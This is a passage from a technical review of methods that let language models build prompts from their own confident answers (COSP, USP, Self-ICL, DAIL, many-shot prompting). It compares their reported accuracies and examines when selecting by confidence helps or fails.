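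Auto-CoT's low average on the smaller PaLM comes largely from MultiArith, where its accuracy was 9.4%. The same model got 67.2% with no demonstrations and 85.0% with COSP. Without voting, the model solved only 24.5% of these problems, so about three-quarters of the demonstrations would be wrong if Auto-CoT selected them no better than chance. The version of GPT-3 that Zhang and colleagues used solved 78.7%, and reached 92.0% with Auto-CoT. Choosing varied demonstrations can be enough when most of the model's answers are right, but when most are wrong, the method also has to find the correct ones.

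Wan and colleagues also tried giving high-entropy questions up to eight demonstrations instead of five. On the smaller PaLM, this barely changed the average accuracy, from 66.28% to 66.32%. Another version starts with five hand-written demonstrations and adds three that COSP selects. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, adding these three raised accuracy from 16.7% to 17.7% for GPT-3 and from 30.3% to 30.8% for the smaller PaLM. The hand-written demonstrations stay in the prompt at both stages, much as the labelled examples stay in a classifier's loss.

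### USP: a different score for each type of task

COSP needs short final answers that it can count. *Universal Self-Adaptive Prompting* (USP), by the same group, extends the idea to other tasks by dividing tasks into three types and using a different confidence score for each. USP produces its candidates from 64 unlabelled inputs per task, so the computation needed to build the demonstrations doesn't grow with the test set.

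For classification, sampling is unnecessary because the model assigns a probability to each possible label. USP rescales these probabilities so that they add up to 1 and computes their entropy, just as for a classifier. If the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.54 and "negative" 0.06, with the rest on words that are not labels, rescaling gives 0.9 and 0.1. When there are few labels, this entropy is more informative than a vote, because sampled answers are more likely to agree by chance. Seven answers to a yes-or-no question, each chosen by tossing a coin, would all agree once in 64 times. A thousand such questions would produce about 16 unanimous votes by chance, more than enough to fill five places.

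For tasks with short answers, such as quiz questions, USP samples several answers and uses the same normalised entropy as COSP. Low entropy is better in both methods, but USP ranks its candidates from the highest score down, so its score is the negative of the entropy.

Neither kind of entropy works for long texts. Seven summaries of an article will almost certainly differ in their wording, so their normalised entropy is 1 even if they have the same content. USP instead measures how much the sampled texts overlap:

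$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j} \text{ROUGE}(y_i, y_j)$$

Here $y_i$ and $y_j$ are two of the $m$ texts the model wrote for the same input, and ROUGE is a standard measure of how much two texts overlap, based on the words they share in the same order. If three summaries have pairwise overlaps of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the score is 0.5. Higher scores are better up to a point, but when several long texts are almost identical, the model may have done something trivial, such as copying the first sentence of the article each time. USP therefore uses the common statistical rule for outliers to drop candidates with unusually high scores. If the middle half of the scores lies between 0.3 and 0.5, the cut-off is $0.5 + 1.5 \times 0.2 = 0.8$.

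In classification, the most confident predictions may all have the same label, so USP sets a quota for each class. With six demonstrations and three classes, it selects the two lowest-entropy predictions from each class. FlexMatch's separate thresholds have a similar aim. A quota guarantees that every class appears, but it brings in less reliable labels when the model is unsure about a class.

The model may never predict some classes. Suppose the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, with the answers "yes", "no" and "not sure", and the model never predicts "not sure". USP takes the inputs where "not sure" had a higher probability than it did on other inputs and gives them that label, even if the probability was only 0.3. If the model is well calibrated, a label with probability 0.3 is wrong 70% of the time. USP still uses these labels so that its examples cover every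 possible answer, whereas FixMatch would reject any label with a confidence below 0.95.

The tests used Google's PaLM and PaLM 2 models. On 15 classification tasks, USP had an average accuracy of 73.8%, compared with 68.2% without demonstrations and 73.3% with five labelled demonstrations. The study also tested randomly selected pseudo-demonstrations, to separate the effect of USP's selection method from the effect of having examples in the prompt.

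### Self-ICL: questions that the model makes up

USP and COSP both require a collection of real questions. *Self-ICL* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) needs only one question and a description of the task. The model writes three new questions of the same type, answers each without demonstrations, and receives all three with their answers as demonstrations for the original question. Self-ICL does not select among the three, so a question the model is very uncertain about still goes into the prompt.

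The only control is the wording of the instruction to write "new", "diverse" and "creative" questions. Models tend to copy the answer from a demonstration that closely resembles the question, and questions modelled on a single example are likely to resemble it. Chen and colleagues call this copying the copying effect. The wording addresses this problem, which Auto-CoT solves with clusters. Removing the three words made the invented questions more similar to the original and reduced accuracy.

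The researchers tested Self-ICL on 5,511 multiple-choice questions from 23 difficult tasks, using a GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions. Average accuracy rose from 50.8% to 53.9% when the model answered directly, and from 53.2% to 55.5% with chains of thought. Three demonstrations with real questions and answers also gave 55.5%. When the model answered directly, replacing its answers to the invented questions with random ones lowered accuracy, but accuracy was still higher than without demonstrations, so some of the benefit must come from something other than correct labels.

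### DAIL: earlier questions, ranked mainly by similarity

Su, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstration Augmentation for Zero-shot In-context Learning*, use questions that the model has already answered. Their method, DAIL, stores every question and the model's answer in a memory bank. The first question has no demonstrations, and later ones draw on the bank. Each stored example $\hat{x}$ gets a score that depends on its similarity to the new question $x$ and on the entropy of the model's answer at the time:

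$$\text{score} = N\big(\text{similarity}(\hat{x}, x)\big) - 0.1\,N\big(H(\hat{x})\big)$$

where $N$ puts the two quantities on a common scale. From the ten best candidates, DAIL selects a set of four (three in some tests) whose members are not too similar to one another. When the bank reaches 2,000 examples, it deletes half, starting with those most similar to the rest.

With a weight of 0.1, entropy mostly decides between stored questions of about equal similarity. Su and colleagues also tested selection without the similarity term, where any weight above zero ranks the examples by entropy alone and a weight of zero selects them at random. Selecting by entropy worked clearly better than selecting at random. With the similarity term included, a small weight on entropy improved accuracy, but a large one lowered it.

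On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, the average accuracies were:

| Model | No demonstrations | Self-ICL | DAIL | Labelled demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 45.4% | 44.6% | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 58.8% | 58.6% | 62.8% | 61.9% |
| OpenChat-7B | 61.9% | 61.4% | 64.5% | 64.1% |

DAIL did slightly better than labelled demonstrations on all three models. Self-ICL did slightly worse than using no demonstrations, which Su and colleagues attribute to these small models' limited ability to write good questions. In one of their examples, the invented questions differed from the original by little more than a letter, and some listed the same answer option twice. Writing new questions also made Self-ICL 47 to 135 times slower than DAIL.

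DAIL favours similar questions, which seems to conflict with Auto-CoT's finding that similar questions mislead the model. The difference may lie in what the demonstrations contain. In the potato problems, the model could imitate an entire faulty calculation, whereas a demonstration in the MMLU test contains only a question and the chosen option. DAIL also improved LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy even though more than half of the answers added to the bank were wrong. On the 23 tasks from the Self-ICL study, DAIL raised GPT-4's accuracy from 64.1% to 73.5%, compared with 72.5% for labelled demonstrations. The GPT-4 test omitted the entropy term because the researchers had no access to the model's probabilities.

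### From classifiers to prompts

Wan and colleagues describe COSP's use of agreement as "conceptually related" to pseudo-labelling and entropy minimisation. The comparison extends to most parts of the classifier methods:

| In a classifier | In a prompted language model |
|---|---|
| First classifier, trained on labelled examples | Pretrained model, which answers without demonstrations |
| Unlabelled training examples | Test questions (COSP), 64 inputs (USP), earlier questions (DAIL) or invented questions (Self-ICL) |
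| Most probable class as pseudo-label | Majority answer, with a chain of thought that leads to it (COSP) |
| Confidence threshold | Ranking by entropy, with a fixed number of places (COSP, USP) |
| Agreement between altered versions of an image (FixMatch) | Agreement between sampled chains (COSP) |
| Lower thresholds for difficult classes (FlexMatch) | Quota for each class (USP) |
| Balance term against collapse | Partly the quota for each class (USP) and the penalty on similar demonstrations (COSP) |
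| Retraining on the pseudo-labels | Second prompt with pseudo-demonstrations |
| Ground-truth labels in the loss | No counterpart, unless hand-written demonstrations stay in the prompt |

Some of these parallels are loose. FixMatch trains the network to give the same answer to both versions of an image, while COSP only checks whether the sampled chains agree. A threshold also lets the number of pseudo-labels vary, down to zero if the classifier is too uncertain, whereas COSP always fills its five places, even when the best candidates are poor.

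The main difference is in the use of entropy. For a model with weights $\theta$, entropy minimisation and COSP's confidence criterion solve different problems:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{x} H\big(p_\theta(x)\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_{x \,\in\, \text{pool}} H(x)$$

Entropy minimisation changes a classifier's weights to make its predictions more certain, whereas COSP keeps the model's weights fixed and uses entropy only to rank finished answers and find questions on which the model is already consistent. Adding the selected demonstrations did lower entropy on every task for which Wan and colleagues compared it before and after, but this was a side effect of the new prompt.

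COSP therefore cannot improve its scores by making the model give every question the same answer, as a classifier can when it minimises entropy without labels. But it can select a question to which all seven chains give the same wrong answer, and then include that answer in the prompt before every test question.

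## Why does choosing confident answers help, and when does it not?

COSP and USP put a model's most confident answers into its prompt as demonstrations. This makes sense only if correct demonstrations help more than wrong ones, and if confident answers are correct more often than less confident ones. Neither assumption holds for every model and task.

### Do the labels in a prompt matter?

The best-known evidence that correct labels hardly matter in demonstrations comes from *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022). It tested six language models, from 774 million to 175 billion weights, on 26 classification and multiple-choice data sets. The prompts contained 16 demonstrations, with either correct or random labels. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points in nearly all cases, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.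 Most models still did better with randomly labelled demonstrations than with none.

With only two classes, half of the random labels are correct by chance, so Min and colleagues also ran a test in which every label was wrong. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, kept 97% of the benefit of demonstrations on multiple-choice questions. In classification its score fell by nearly 10 points but stayed well above its score without demonstrations.

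Other parts of the demonstrations mattered more. Replacing the inputs with sentences from unrelated text lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most settings. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. The demonstrations seem to help mainly by showing what the inputs look like, which answers are possible and how to write them down. A model's own guesses can show all of this even when they are wrong.

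However, none of these tasks used chains of thought. Unlike a wrong label, which is only a word or a short phrase, a wrong solution contains a faulty method that the model can imitate, as it did in the problem about Henry's dollars. The finding therefore may not extend to the demonstrations that COSP selects.

### Random labels on purpose

Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Z-ICL*, turned the finding into a method that doesn't try to get the labels right. It needs only the names of the classes and a large collection of ordinary text. To decide whether a review is "great" or "terrible", it works as follows:

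1. Find the 16 sentences in the collection that are most similar to the review.
2. Replace each one with the sentence next to it in the original text.
3. Give each of these a random label, but write "good" or "bad" instead of "great" or "terrible".
4. Put the 16 pairs in the prompt and let the model choose between "great" and "terrible" for the review.

The neighbouring sentences and the synonyms are meant to limit the copying effect. To measure this effect, Lyu and colleagues put the test input among the demonstrations with the wrong label. GPT-J then gave that wrong label 73.9% of the time, and GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights, gave it 81.7%. Random labels also did much more harm when the demonstrations were the training examples most similar to the test input than when they were a random sample. Whether a label is correct therefore matters more when its input resembles the test input,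 which fits Auto-CoT's results with similar problems.

On six data sets whose type of text appears in the collection, GPT-J scored 61.0% without demonstrations and 65.8% with Z-ICL. Without Z-ICL's two precautions against copying, it scored 58.5%, so using very similar sentences with random labels was worse than using no demonstrations. With sixteen correctly labelled examples, it scored 67.9%. Z-ICL is limited to tasks whose labels have synonyms, which rules out most questions with factual or numerical answers.

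### Larger models follow the labels

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) used a harsher test than random labels. They flipped every label in the demonstrations, labelling positive reviews "negative" and negative reviews "positive", but scored the answers against the true labels. A model that ignores the flipped labels keeps its accuracy, while one that follows them falls below 50%.

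When the labels were flipped, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Reversing every answer would have given 9.7%, so the model followed the flipped labels most of the time. Small models barely changed, and even the largest GPT-3 model, which was also the largest that Min and colleagues had tested, only fell to about the level of guessing. The two studies therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest, because random labels did little harm in models that make little use of labels.

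Instruction tuning, which trains a model on many tasks phrased as instructions, made models better at learning from labels but even more influenced by what the words normally mean. With flipped labels, the accuracy of Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, but its instruction-tuned version never fell clearly below 50%. Jerry Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", whose meanings could be learned only from the demonstrations. The instruction-tuned models did better than the originals on this test, by 9.6 points for the smallest model.

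Wrong labels do lower the accuracy of more recent models of modest size. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights on eight classification tasks. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 69.5% without demonstrations, 79.3% with eight correct ones and 52.8% with eight flipped ones. On film reviews, where it had been right more than 90% of the time, about half of its answers followed the flipped labels.

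Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size cannot learn a reversed rule, and cites a "semantic override rate" of zero. But this rate is zero by definition, because it counts answers that match both the true label and its flipped version, which no answer can do. The accuracies are more informative, and they depend heavily on the task. For recognising duplicate questions, flipped demonstrations raised accuracy from 40.6% to 71.6% and correct ones raised it to 78.4%, so most of the gain on that task did not depend on the labels being right.

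### How much of USP's gain comes from choosing?

If demonstrations help even when they are wrong, some of USP's improvement should appear without any selection by confidence. Wan and colleagues tested this with a baseline that picks pseudo-demonstrations at random from the model's own answers. The summaries in the table are scored with a version of ROUGE that counts shared words, and the last column gives the random baseline's share of USP's total gain:

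| Tasks | No demonstrations | Random own answers | USP | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification (15 tasks) | 68.21 | 72.47 | 73.80 | 76% |
| Short answers (5 tasks) | 52.39 | 58.92 | 60.64 | 79% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (23 tasks) | 49.50 | 52.01 | 54.18 | 54% |
| Summaries (2 data sets) | 19.3 | 19.6 | 24.9 | 5% |

The researchers tested PaLM 2 with chains of thought on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The other rows are for the largest PaLM model. In classification, 4.26 points of the 5.59-point gain came from including any of the model's own answers in the prompt, and selecting the answers added only 1.33.

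The remaining share does not cleanly measure the effect of choosing confident answers either, because USP also penalises similar demonstrations and the random baseline does not. But the baseline keeps USP's filters for unusable answers and, in classification, its quota for each class, so random selection without these safeguards might have done worse.

On five of the 15 classification tasks, PaLM got only 44% to 51% right without demonstrations, and on these USP was on average 3.5 points better than random selection. On the other ten, the average difference was 0.2 points. This would be expected if correct demonstrations help, because when most answers are correct, random selection also picks mostly correct ones. But with the smaller PaLM, USP was only 0.1 points better than random selection on the six tasks where the model got less than half right. On three of these, the model was close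 to guessing, with 37% to 38% right and three possible answers, so its confidence may have been a poor guide to which answers were correct.

The 5% for summaries is the least reliable figure. USP put the same pseudo-demonstration in front of every article in a data set, and there were only two data sets, so the result depends on the choice of two demonstrations. Nearly all of the gain came from one data set, WikiLingua, where the score rose from 20.1 to 30.5. On the other, XSum, it rose from 18.4 to 19.3, and Auto-CoT scored higher, at 20.5. The figure also depends on the measure used. By BLEURT, which uses a trained model to judge text quality, random selection accounts for about 60% of the gain instead of 5%.

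Comparisons with labelled demonstrations also indicate how much correctness matters. In classification, five labelled demonstrations were no better than USP. On BIG-Bench Hard, three gave 60.39%, more than six points above USP. Wan and colleagues also combined one labelled demonstration with two that USP had selected, which gave 55.80%, about halfway between the results for one labelled demonstration (51.20%) and three (60.36%). So on hard reasoning tasks, the model's own confident solutions are useful but do not fully replace correct ones.

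### Are confident answers more often right?

In both studies by Wan and colleagues, confident answers were usually more likely to be correct. For COSP, they compared the entropy of seven sampled answers with whether the majority answer was right. Correct answers had lower entropy, and the correlation was statistically significant (p < 0.00001) for every combination of model and task except GPT-3 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, where it was only 0.04. Entropy also separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly in arithmetic than on questions with a few fixed options.

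For USP, the researchers plotted the confidence score against the quality of the answers to the 64 unlabelled inputs, and again found that the two generally rose together. The plots for single classification tasks are rough, since they divide the inputs into ten groups of six or seven. When they combined all the classification tasks, the more confident answers were still better than average for both sizes of PaLM.

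Wan and colleagues say that USP needs well-calibrated outputs, but picking the best few answers doesn't require good calibration. Suppose a model reports 99% confidence on questions where it is right 80% of the time, and 90% on questions where it is right half the time. The model is badly overconfident, but ranking its answers by confidence still puts the more accurate group first. The success of selection depends on how many of the top-ranked answers are right.

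That number depends on the model's accuracy as well as on its confidence. Let $a$ be the share of questions the model gets right, $u$ the chance that all the samples agree when the majority answer is right, and $w$ the chance that they all agree when it is wrong. The share of unanimous answers that are right is then

$$\frac{a\,u}{a\,u + (1-a)\,w}$$

Suppose that right answers are unanimous 40% of the time and wrong ones only 5% of the time. If a method picks five unanimous answers, the expected results are:

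| Accuracy on all questions | Share of unanimous answers that are right | Right answers among five unanimous ones | Right answers among five random ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 95% | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| 25% | 73% | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 47% | 2.4 | 0.5 |

Agreement is equally informative in all three rows because $u$ and $w$ do not change. But at 10% accuracy there are so many wrong answers that even the few unanimous ones outnumber the unanimous right ones. In practice $w$ probably also rises as accuracy falls, because a model that does not understand a type of problem may make the same mistake every time.

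### When the selected answers are wrong

This seems to be what happened to GPT-3 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. It solved 10.2% of them without demonstrations and 8.7% with COSP, the only case in which COSP lowered accuracy. Wan and colleagues found that most of the selected demonstrations were wrong, including three of the four that they print. In one of these, firefighters want to raise $6,300 and have raised $2,100 in three hours, and the question is how many hours they need in total. The model divided 6,300 by 2,100 and answered 3 instead of 9. Dividing the two amounts is a natural step towards the solution, which is why many reasoning chains could stop there and agree on the wrong answer.

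Adding five hand-written demonstrations with true labels to those from COSP reversed the loss, and GPT-3 did 7.5 points better than without demonstrations. Wan and colleagues attribute this mainly to the labels making agreement a useful sign of correctness again. But the five labelled demonstrations alone account for 6.5 of those points.

Using lower-ranked answers can also introduce errors. When COSP gave extra demonstrations to high-entropy questions, the smaller PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 30.2% to 28.2%, because the extra demonstrations contained more mistakes.

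Auto-CoT can fail when it puts a weak model's answers into the prompt unchecked. On MultiArith, accuracy dropped to 9.4% with the smaller PaLM, but rose from 95.2% to 99.0% with the larger PaLM and from 50.3% to 78.5% with GPT-3. On AddSub, which contains addition and subtraction problems, all five demonstrations that Auto-CoT chose for GPT-3 were wrong, including one that added 7 lemons and 9 lemons to get 14. Accuracy fell from 43.5% to 31.9%. COSP chose five correct solutions from the same model's answers, and accuracy rose to 61.5%.

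The larger PaLM was less sensitive to flawed demonstrations, which seems to contradict the finding that larger models follow labels more closely. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because the larger model's mistakes tend to be small, such as a slip in one calculation, so the rest of the solution is still a good example. Weaker models produce repetitive text and gibberish, or misunderstand the problem altogether.

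### When agreement is cheap

When there are few possible answers, a model's bias towards one of them can make its samples agree far more often than they would by chance. If a model answers "no" with probability 0.9 whatever the question, seven samples will all be "no" with probability $0.9^7 \approx 0.48$. The sampled answers would then have zero entropy for nearly half the questions, even though they don't depend on the questions.

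The COSP results fit this concern. Across four arithmetic data sets and three models, COSP did better than Auto-CoT in 11 of 12 combinations. On StrategyQA and CSQA, a set of everyday questions with five options, Auto-CoT did better in four of six. Choosing confident answers therefore worked well when the answer could be any number, but on questions with fixed options it was often no better than choosing varied questions, as Auto-CoT does.

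Agreement on the final answer also doesn't show whether the reasoning is sound. One StrategyQA question asked whether Christina Aguilera was born in "the forgotten borough". GPT-3's chain of thought only numbered the words of the question before answering yes, which was wrong, but COSP still selected it as a demonstration. In another selected demonstration, the reasoning concluded that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, but the answer given was no. That answer counts as correct, but the demonstration teaches the model to contradict its own reasoning. Wan and colleagues suggest that future versions could compare the intermediate steps as well as the answers.

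In long texts, high confidence can mean that the model is not doing the task. When asked for a summary, PaLM sometimes continued the article instead, with extreme confidence. Using one of these continuations as the demonstration could significantly reduce the quality of the summaries. USP's outlier rule is meant to remove them.

### Confident models gain less

Wan and colleagues found that USP helped less, and sometimes hurt, on tasks where the model was already confident. They compared the average confidence score on the 64 unlabelled inputs with the relative improvement from adding pseudo-demonstrations, for classification with PaLM and for BIG-Bench Hard with PaLM 2. Their explanation is that a confident model needs less guidance. Since the average score requires no labels, a user could calculate it before deciding whether to add demonstrations.

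Part of this trend comes from measuring the gain as a relative improvement. A rise from 45% to 50% is an 11% gain, while a rise from 90% to 95% is only 6%. Low confidence also doesn't guarantee a benefit, because an uncertain model may have few correct answers to select from, as with GPT-3 on GSM8K. The gain is probably largest on tasks of medium difficulty, where there is room for improvement and confidence still identifies enough correct answers.

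How much a model gains seems to depend more on its room for improvement than on its size. COSP improved average accuracy by 15.7 points for GPT-3, 10.4 for the smaller PaLM and only 3.5 for the larger one, which on its own suggests that better models need demonstrations less. In the USP tests, however, the larger PaLM gained more than the smaller one, by 5.6 points against 2.8 in classification. The larger model averaged only 68% on the USP classification tasks, so it had more room to improve than in the COSP tests, where it already scored about 89% or more on three of the six data sets.

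The same reasoning suggests that demonstrations should add little on tasks that current reasoning models solve without help. They may still help on harder tasks. GPT-4 gained more than nine points on difficult questions when given DAIL's pseudo-demonstrations. But GPT-4 and the models tested in COSP and USP are older, and training a model to write long chains of thought by default could change how it uses examples, so the COSP and USP results cannot settle whether demonstrations still help reasoning models.

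### How training affects confidence

Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, ask why a model's certainty should have anything to do with the truth. They follow the answer distribution as a chain of thought unfolds. For step $k$ they define the drop in entropy and the change in the log-probability of the correct answer $a^*$:

$$\delta_k = H(A \mid q, c_{<k}) - H(A \mid q, c_{\le k}), \qquad \Delta_k = \ln \frac{p(a^* \mid q, c_{\le k})}{p(a^* \mid q, c_{<k})}$$

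where $A$ is the answer, $q$ is the question and $c$ is the chain so far. Suppose the correct answer starts at 0.4 and a wrong one at 0.6, and the next step changes these to 0.1 and 0.9. The entropy drops by 0.673 − 0.325 = 0.348 nats, but $\Delta_k = \ln 0.25 = -1.39$, so the model has become more certain and less correct. Entropy is a useful guide only if $\Delta_k$ is positive on average over the steps that lower the entropy.

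They argue that pretraining alone gives no reason to expect confident answers to be correct more often, because it only rewards text that is easy to predict. Training on correct solutions does give a reason, since their steps lead to the right answer, and so does reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. If they are right, ground-truth labels have shaped the confidence score before COSP or USP uses it.

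To test the idea, they let 16 open models complete partial chains many times and estimated the answer distribution at each point. They then calculated, for each chain, the correlation between the entropy and the surprisal of the correct answer, $-\ln p(a^*)$. A positive value means that the correct answer becomes more likely as the model becomes more certain. Some of the averages were:

| Model | Training | GSM8K | MATH |
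|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Pretraining only | −0.32 | −0.39 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Pretraining only | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction-tuned | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled, 7B | Trained for reasoning | 0.80 | −0.77 |

Instruction tuning raised the correlation in nearly every case, but it is not always necessary, since Qwen already had a strong correlation on GSM8K after pretraining. On MATH, a set of competition problems, several models had correlations near or below zero, and the model trained for reasoning had the lowest. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues attribute the weak results on MATH to problems that exceed the models' abilities. That is plausible for the smallest models, but difficulty alone doesn't explain why the reasoning model's correlation was so much lower than that of an instruction-tuned LLaMA of similar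 size.

These correlations do not measure calibration. The probability of the correct answer can rise with certainty throughout a chain even when the model's confidence is 95% on questions it gets right only 70% of the time. The correlations also compare points within one chain, whereas COSP compares different questions. Better alignment between certainty and correctness after training therefore makes COSP's assumption more plausible, but it doesn't establish that assumption or show that post-training improves calibration.

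Legrand, Kardos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation*, use confidence to choose between the steps of a single solution. They note that language models tend to be overconfident, but their method only needs to rank alternatives. At each step the model writes several continuations and keeps the one with the highest self-certainty, which measures how far its predictions for the next token are from treating every token as equally likely. With $V$ tokens in the vocabulary, the self-certainty of one prediction is

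$$-\frac{1}{V}\sum_{j=1}^{V} \ln (V p_j)$$

and the score of a step is the average over its tokens. If there were only two tokens, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 would give 0, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 would give 0.51.

One study tested five instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights on 500 competition problems and on 100 GSM8K problems in English and Danish. Choosing the most certain step did better than writing a single solution, and often matched or outperformed a majority vote that used a similar amount of text. Correct solutions were also more certain than wrong ones from the first steps onwards.

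In a test of one model with 3 billion weights on 100 problems, accuracy was highest when the model chose the most certain of 16 continuations only in the first few steps. Choosing this way at every step reduced accuracy. Legrand and colleagues attribute this to over-optimisation, in which repeated selection favours continuations that score well on confidence but contain bad reasoning.

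## What happens with hundreds of self-labelled examples, or several rounds of labelling?

COSP and USP put only a handful of a model's own answers into the prompt. Context windows, the amount of text a model can take in at once, have since grown to hold hundreds or thousands of examples. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024) found that filling this space with demonstrations substantially raised accuracy on a wide range of tasks. Because so many correct answers are expensive to collect, they also tried two cheaper kinds of prompt. A "reinforced" prompt uses the model's own worked solutions as demonstrations, keeping only those that end in the correct answer. An "unsupervised" prompt contains problems without solutions.

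### Prompts with and without true answers

Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Few to Many*, measured how much the filter in a reinforced prompt adds. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro 75 labelled problems for each of 16 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, and the average accuracies were:

| Demonstrations | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Problems and true answers, no reasoning | 74.2% |
| The model's own reasoning for all 75 problems | 74.1% |
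| Reasoning that the model wrote after seeing the true answer | 78.7% |
| The model's own reasoning, only where it led to the true answer | 79.6% |
| The same, after two more rounds | 82.4% |
| Selected examples and rewritten solutions (BRIDGE) | 87.1% |

The filter raised accuracy by more than five points, although it left fewer demonstrations in the prompt. In the additional rounds, the model solved the 75 problems again with its earlier correct solutions as demonstrations. These rounds helped Gemini 1.5 Pro moderately on this task, but brought no significant gain on two sets of mathematics problems or with a smaller Gemini model.

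Wan and colleagues (2025) propose BRIDGE, a method that adds a search between rounds. It tries 32 subsets of the correct solutions, measures how well each works as a prompt on labelled problems, and prompts the model with the best one to write new solutions. A few examples often account for most of the benefit. On one task, fewer than 20 well-chosen demonstrations did almost as well as all 42. The method uses ground-truth labels both to filter the solutions and to score the subsets.

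Unsupervised prompts contain problems without answers. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) suggests that they work because the problems cue skills the model already has. If so, answers are strictly necessary only for a truly new task. However, the benefit can be small. In *MAPLE*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash unlabelled questions about dates and others from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The improvement was marginal and unstable compared with that from labelled demonstrations.

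Adding more solutions to a prompt doesn't always help, even when they are correct. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested prompts with up to 128 correct solutions in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*. For models without a built-in reasoning phase, adding more solutions had unstable effects and often reduced accuracy, even at 70 billion weights. Reasoning models improved much more steadily. Qwen3-14B solved 66.2% of a set of geometry problems with 16 solutions in the prompt and 73.1% with 128, and its own reasoning became 24% shorter. So examples can still help models that reason by default, at least when the solutions are correct.

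Chung and colleagues also found that choosing the most similar problems lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks, because two problems can look alike and still need different methods. Similar problems had also caused errors in Auto-CoT when the model's own solutions were wrong, but in this study the solutions came from the data sets. The order of the demonstrations mattered more as their number grew, whereas in classification it matters less. Weaker models did best with their own solutions, perhaps because they found these easier to follow.

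### Naive-SemiICL: confidence instead of true answers

A reinforced prompt needs a true answer for every problem it uses. Gu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Self-Generated Annotations*, replace this check with the model's confidence. Their basic method, Naive-SemiICL, labels everything once:

1. Put a few labelled examples, usually 16, into the prompt.
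2. Have the model label every input in a pool of up to 5,000 and give each label a confidence score.
3. Keep the labels whose score is at or above the 90th percentile.
4. Combine up to 2,000 of these with the labelled examples in a new prompt, and use it for every test input.

A tenth of 5,000 is 500, so a prompt with 2,000 examples must include more than the most confident tenth. Ties in confidence probably explain this. If the model gives 2,000 labels a confidence of 0.95 and none scores higher, all 2,000 meet the threshold.

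The tests used GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024, on five classification tasks, six translation tasks and five reasoning tasks. In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini had no labelled examples. Pseudo-demonstrations raised its accuracy from 61.5% to 78.0% on BANKING77, a data set of bank customers' questions sorted into 77 types. Scores rose on all 16 data sets, with an average relative gain of 11.4%.

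A large part of that average comes from one data set, Date, which contains questions about calendar dates. Accuracy on Date rose from 40% to 65%, a relative gain of 62.5%. This result is hard to trust because other tables in the same paper report conflicting accuracies for Naive-SemiICL with the same model on Date, some 42% or less and another 79%. Without Date, the average gain is about 8%.

With 16 labelled examples in the prompt, Naive-SemiICL improved on those examples alone by an average of 9.9%. Without the confidence filter, the same method did worse than the labelled examples alone in 20 of 32 combinations of model and data set. In the USP tests, however, randomly chosen answers had supplied about three-quarters of the gain in classification. The results probably differ because USP's baseline had no demonstrations, whereas 16 labelled examples already show the format and the possible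 answers, so further examples have to help mainly through correct labels.

Gu and colleagues use reinforced prompts as an upper limit, since these have a perfect filter for final answers. GPT-4o-mini's accuracies on four of the reasoning tasks were:

| Task | Confidence filter | True-answer filter |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 42.4% | 54.5% |
| Competition mathematics | 40.8% | 42.6% |
| Logical deduction | 90.0% | 93.0% |
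| Geometric shapes | 78.0% | 78.0% |

The true answers made the largest difference on GPQA, where the model got only 36% right without demonstrations. As with GPT-3 on GSM8K, confidence is a weaker filter when most answers are wrong.

### Three ways to measure confidence

For "verbalised confidence", the model writes a number between 0 and 1 next to its answer, which takes a single call. Self-consistency takes ten, one for each sampled answer. The measure that Gu and colleagues call entropy is

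$$-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \ln P(w_i \mid w_{<i})$$

where $w_i$ is the $i$-th of the $L$ tokens in the answer. This is the average negative log-probability of the tokens that the model wrote. Real entropy would also depend on how the remaining probability is spread over the alternatives. An answer whose three tokens had probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 scores $(0.105 + 0.105 + 0.693)/3 = 0.301$. Since the score is lowest when the model is most certain and the filter keeps high scores, the experiments presumably reversed the sign.

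For translations, agreement between samples is hard to judge. Instead, a further measure has the model translate its output back into English and compares the result with the original sentence. The average results were:

| Tasks and model | Verbalised | Self-consistency | "Entropy" | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, GPT-4o-mini | 79.5 | 81.3 | – | – |
| Classification, GPT-4o | 83.9 | 84.2 | – | – |
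| Translation, GPT-4o-mini | 35.7 | – | 34.8 | 35.1 |
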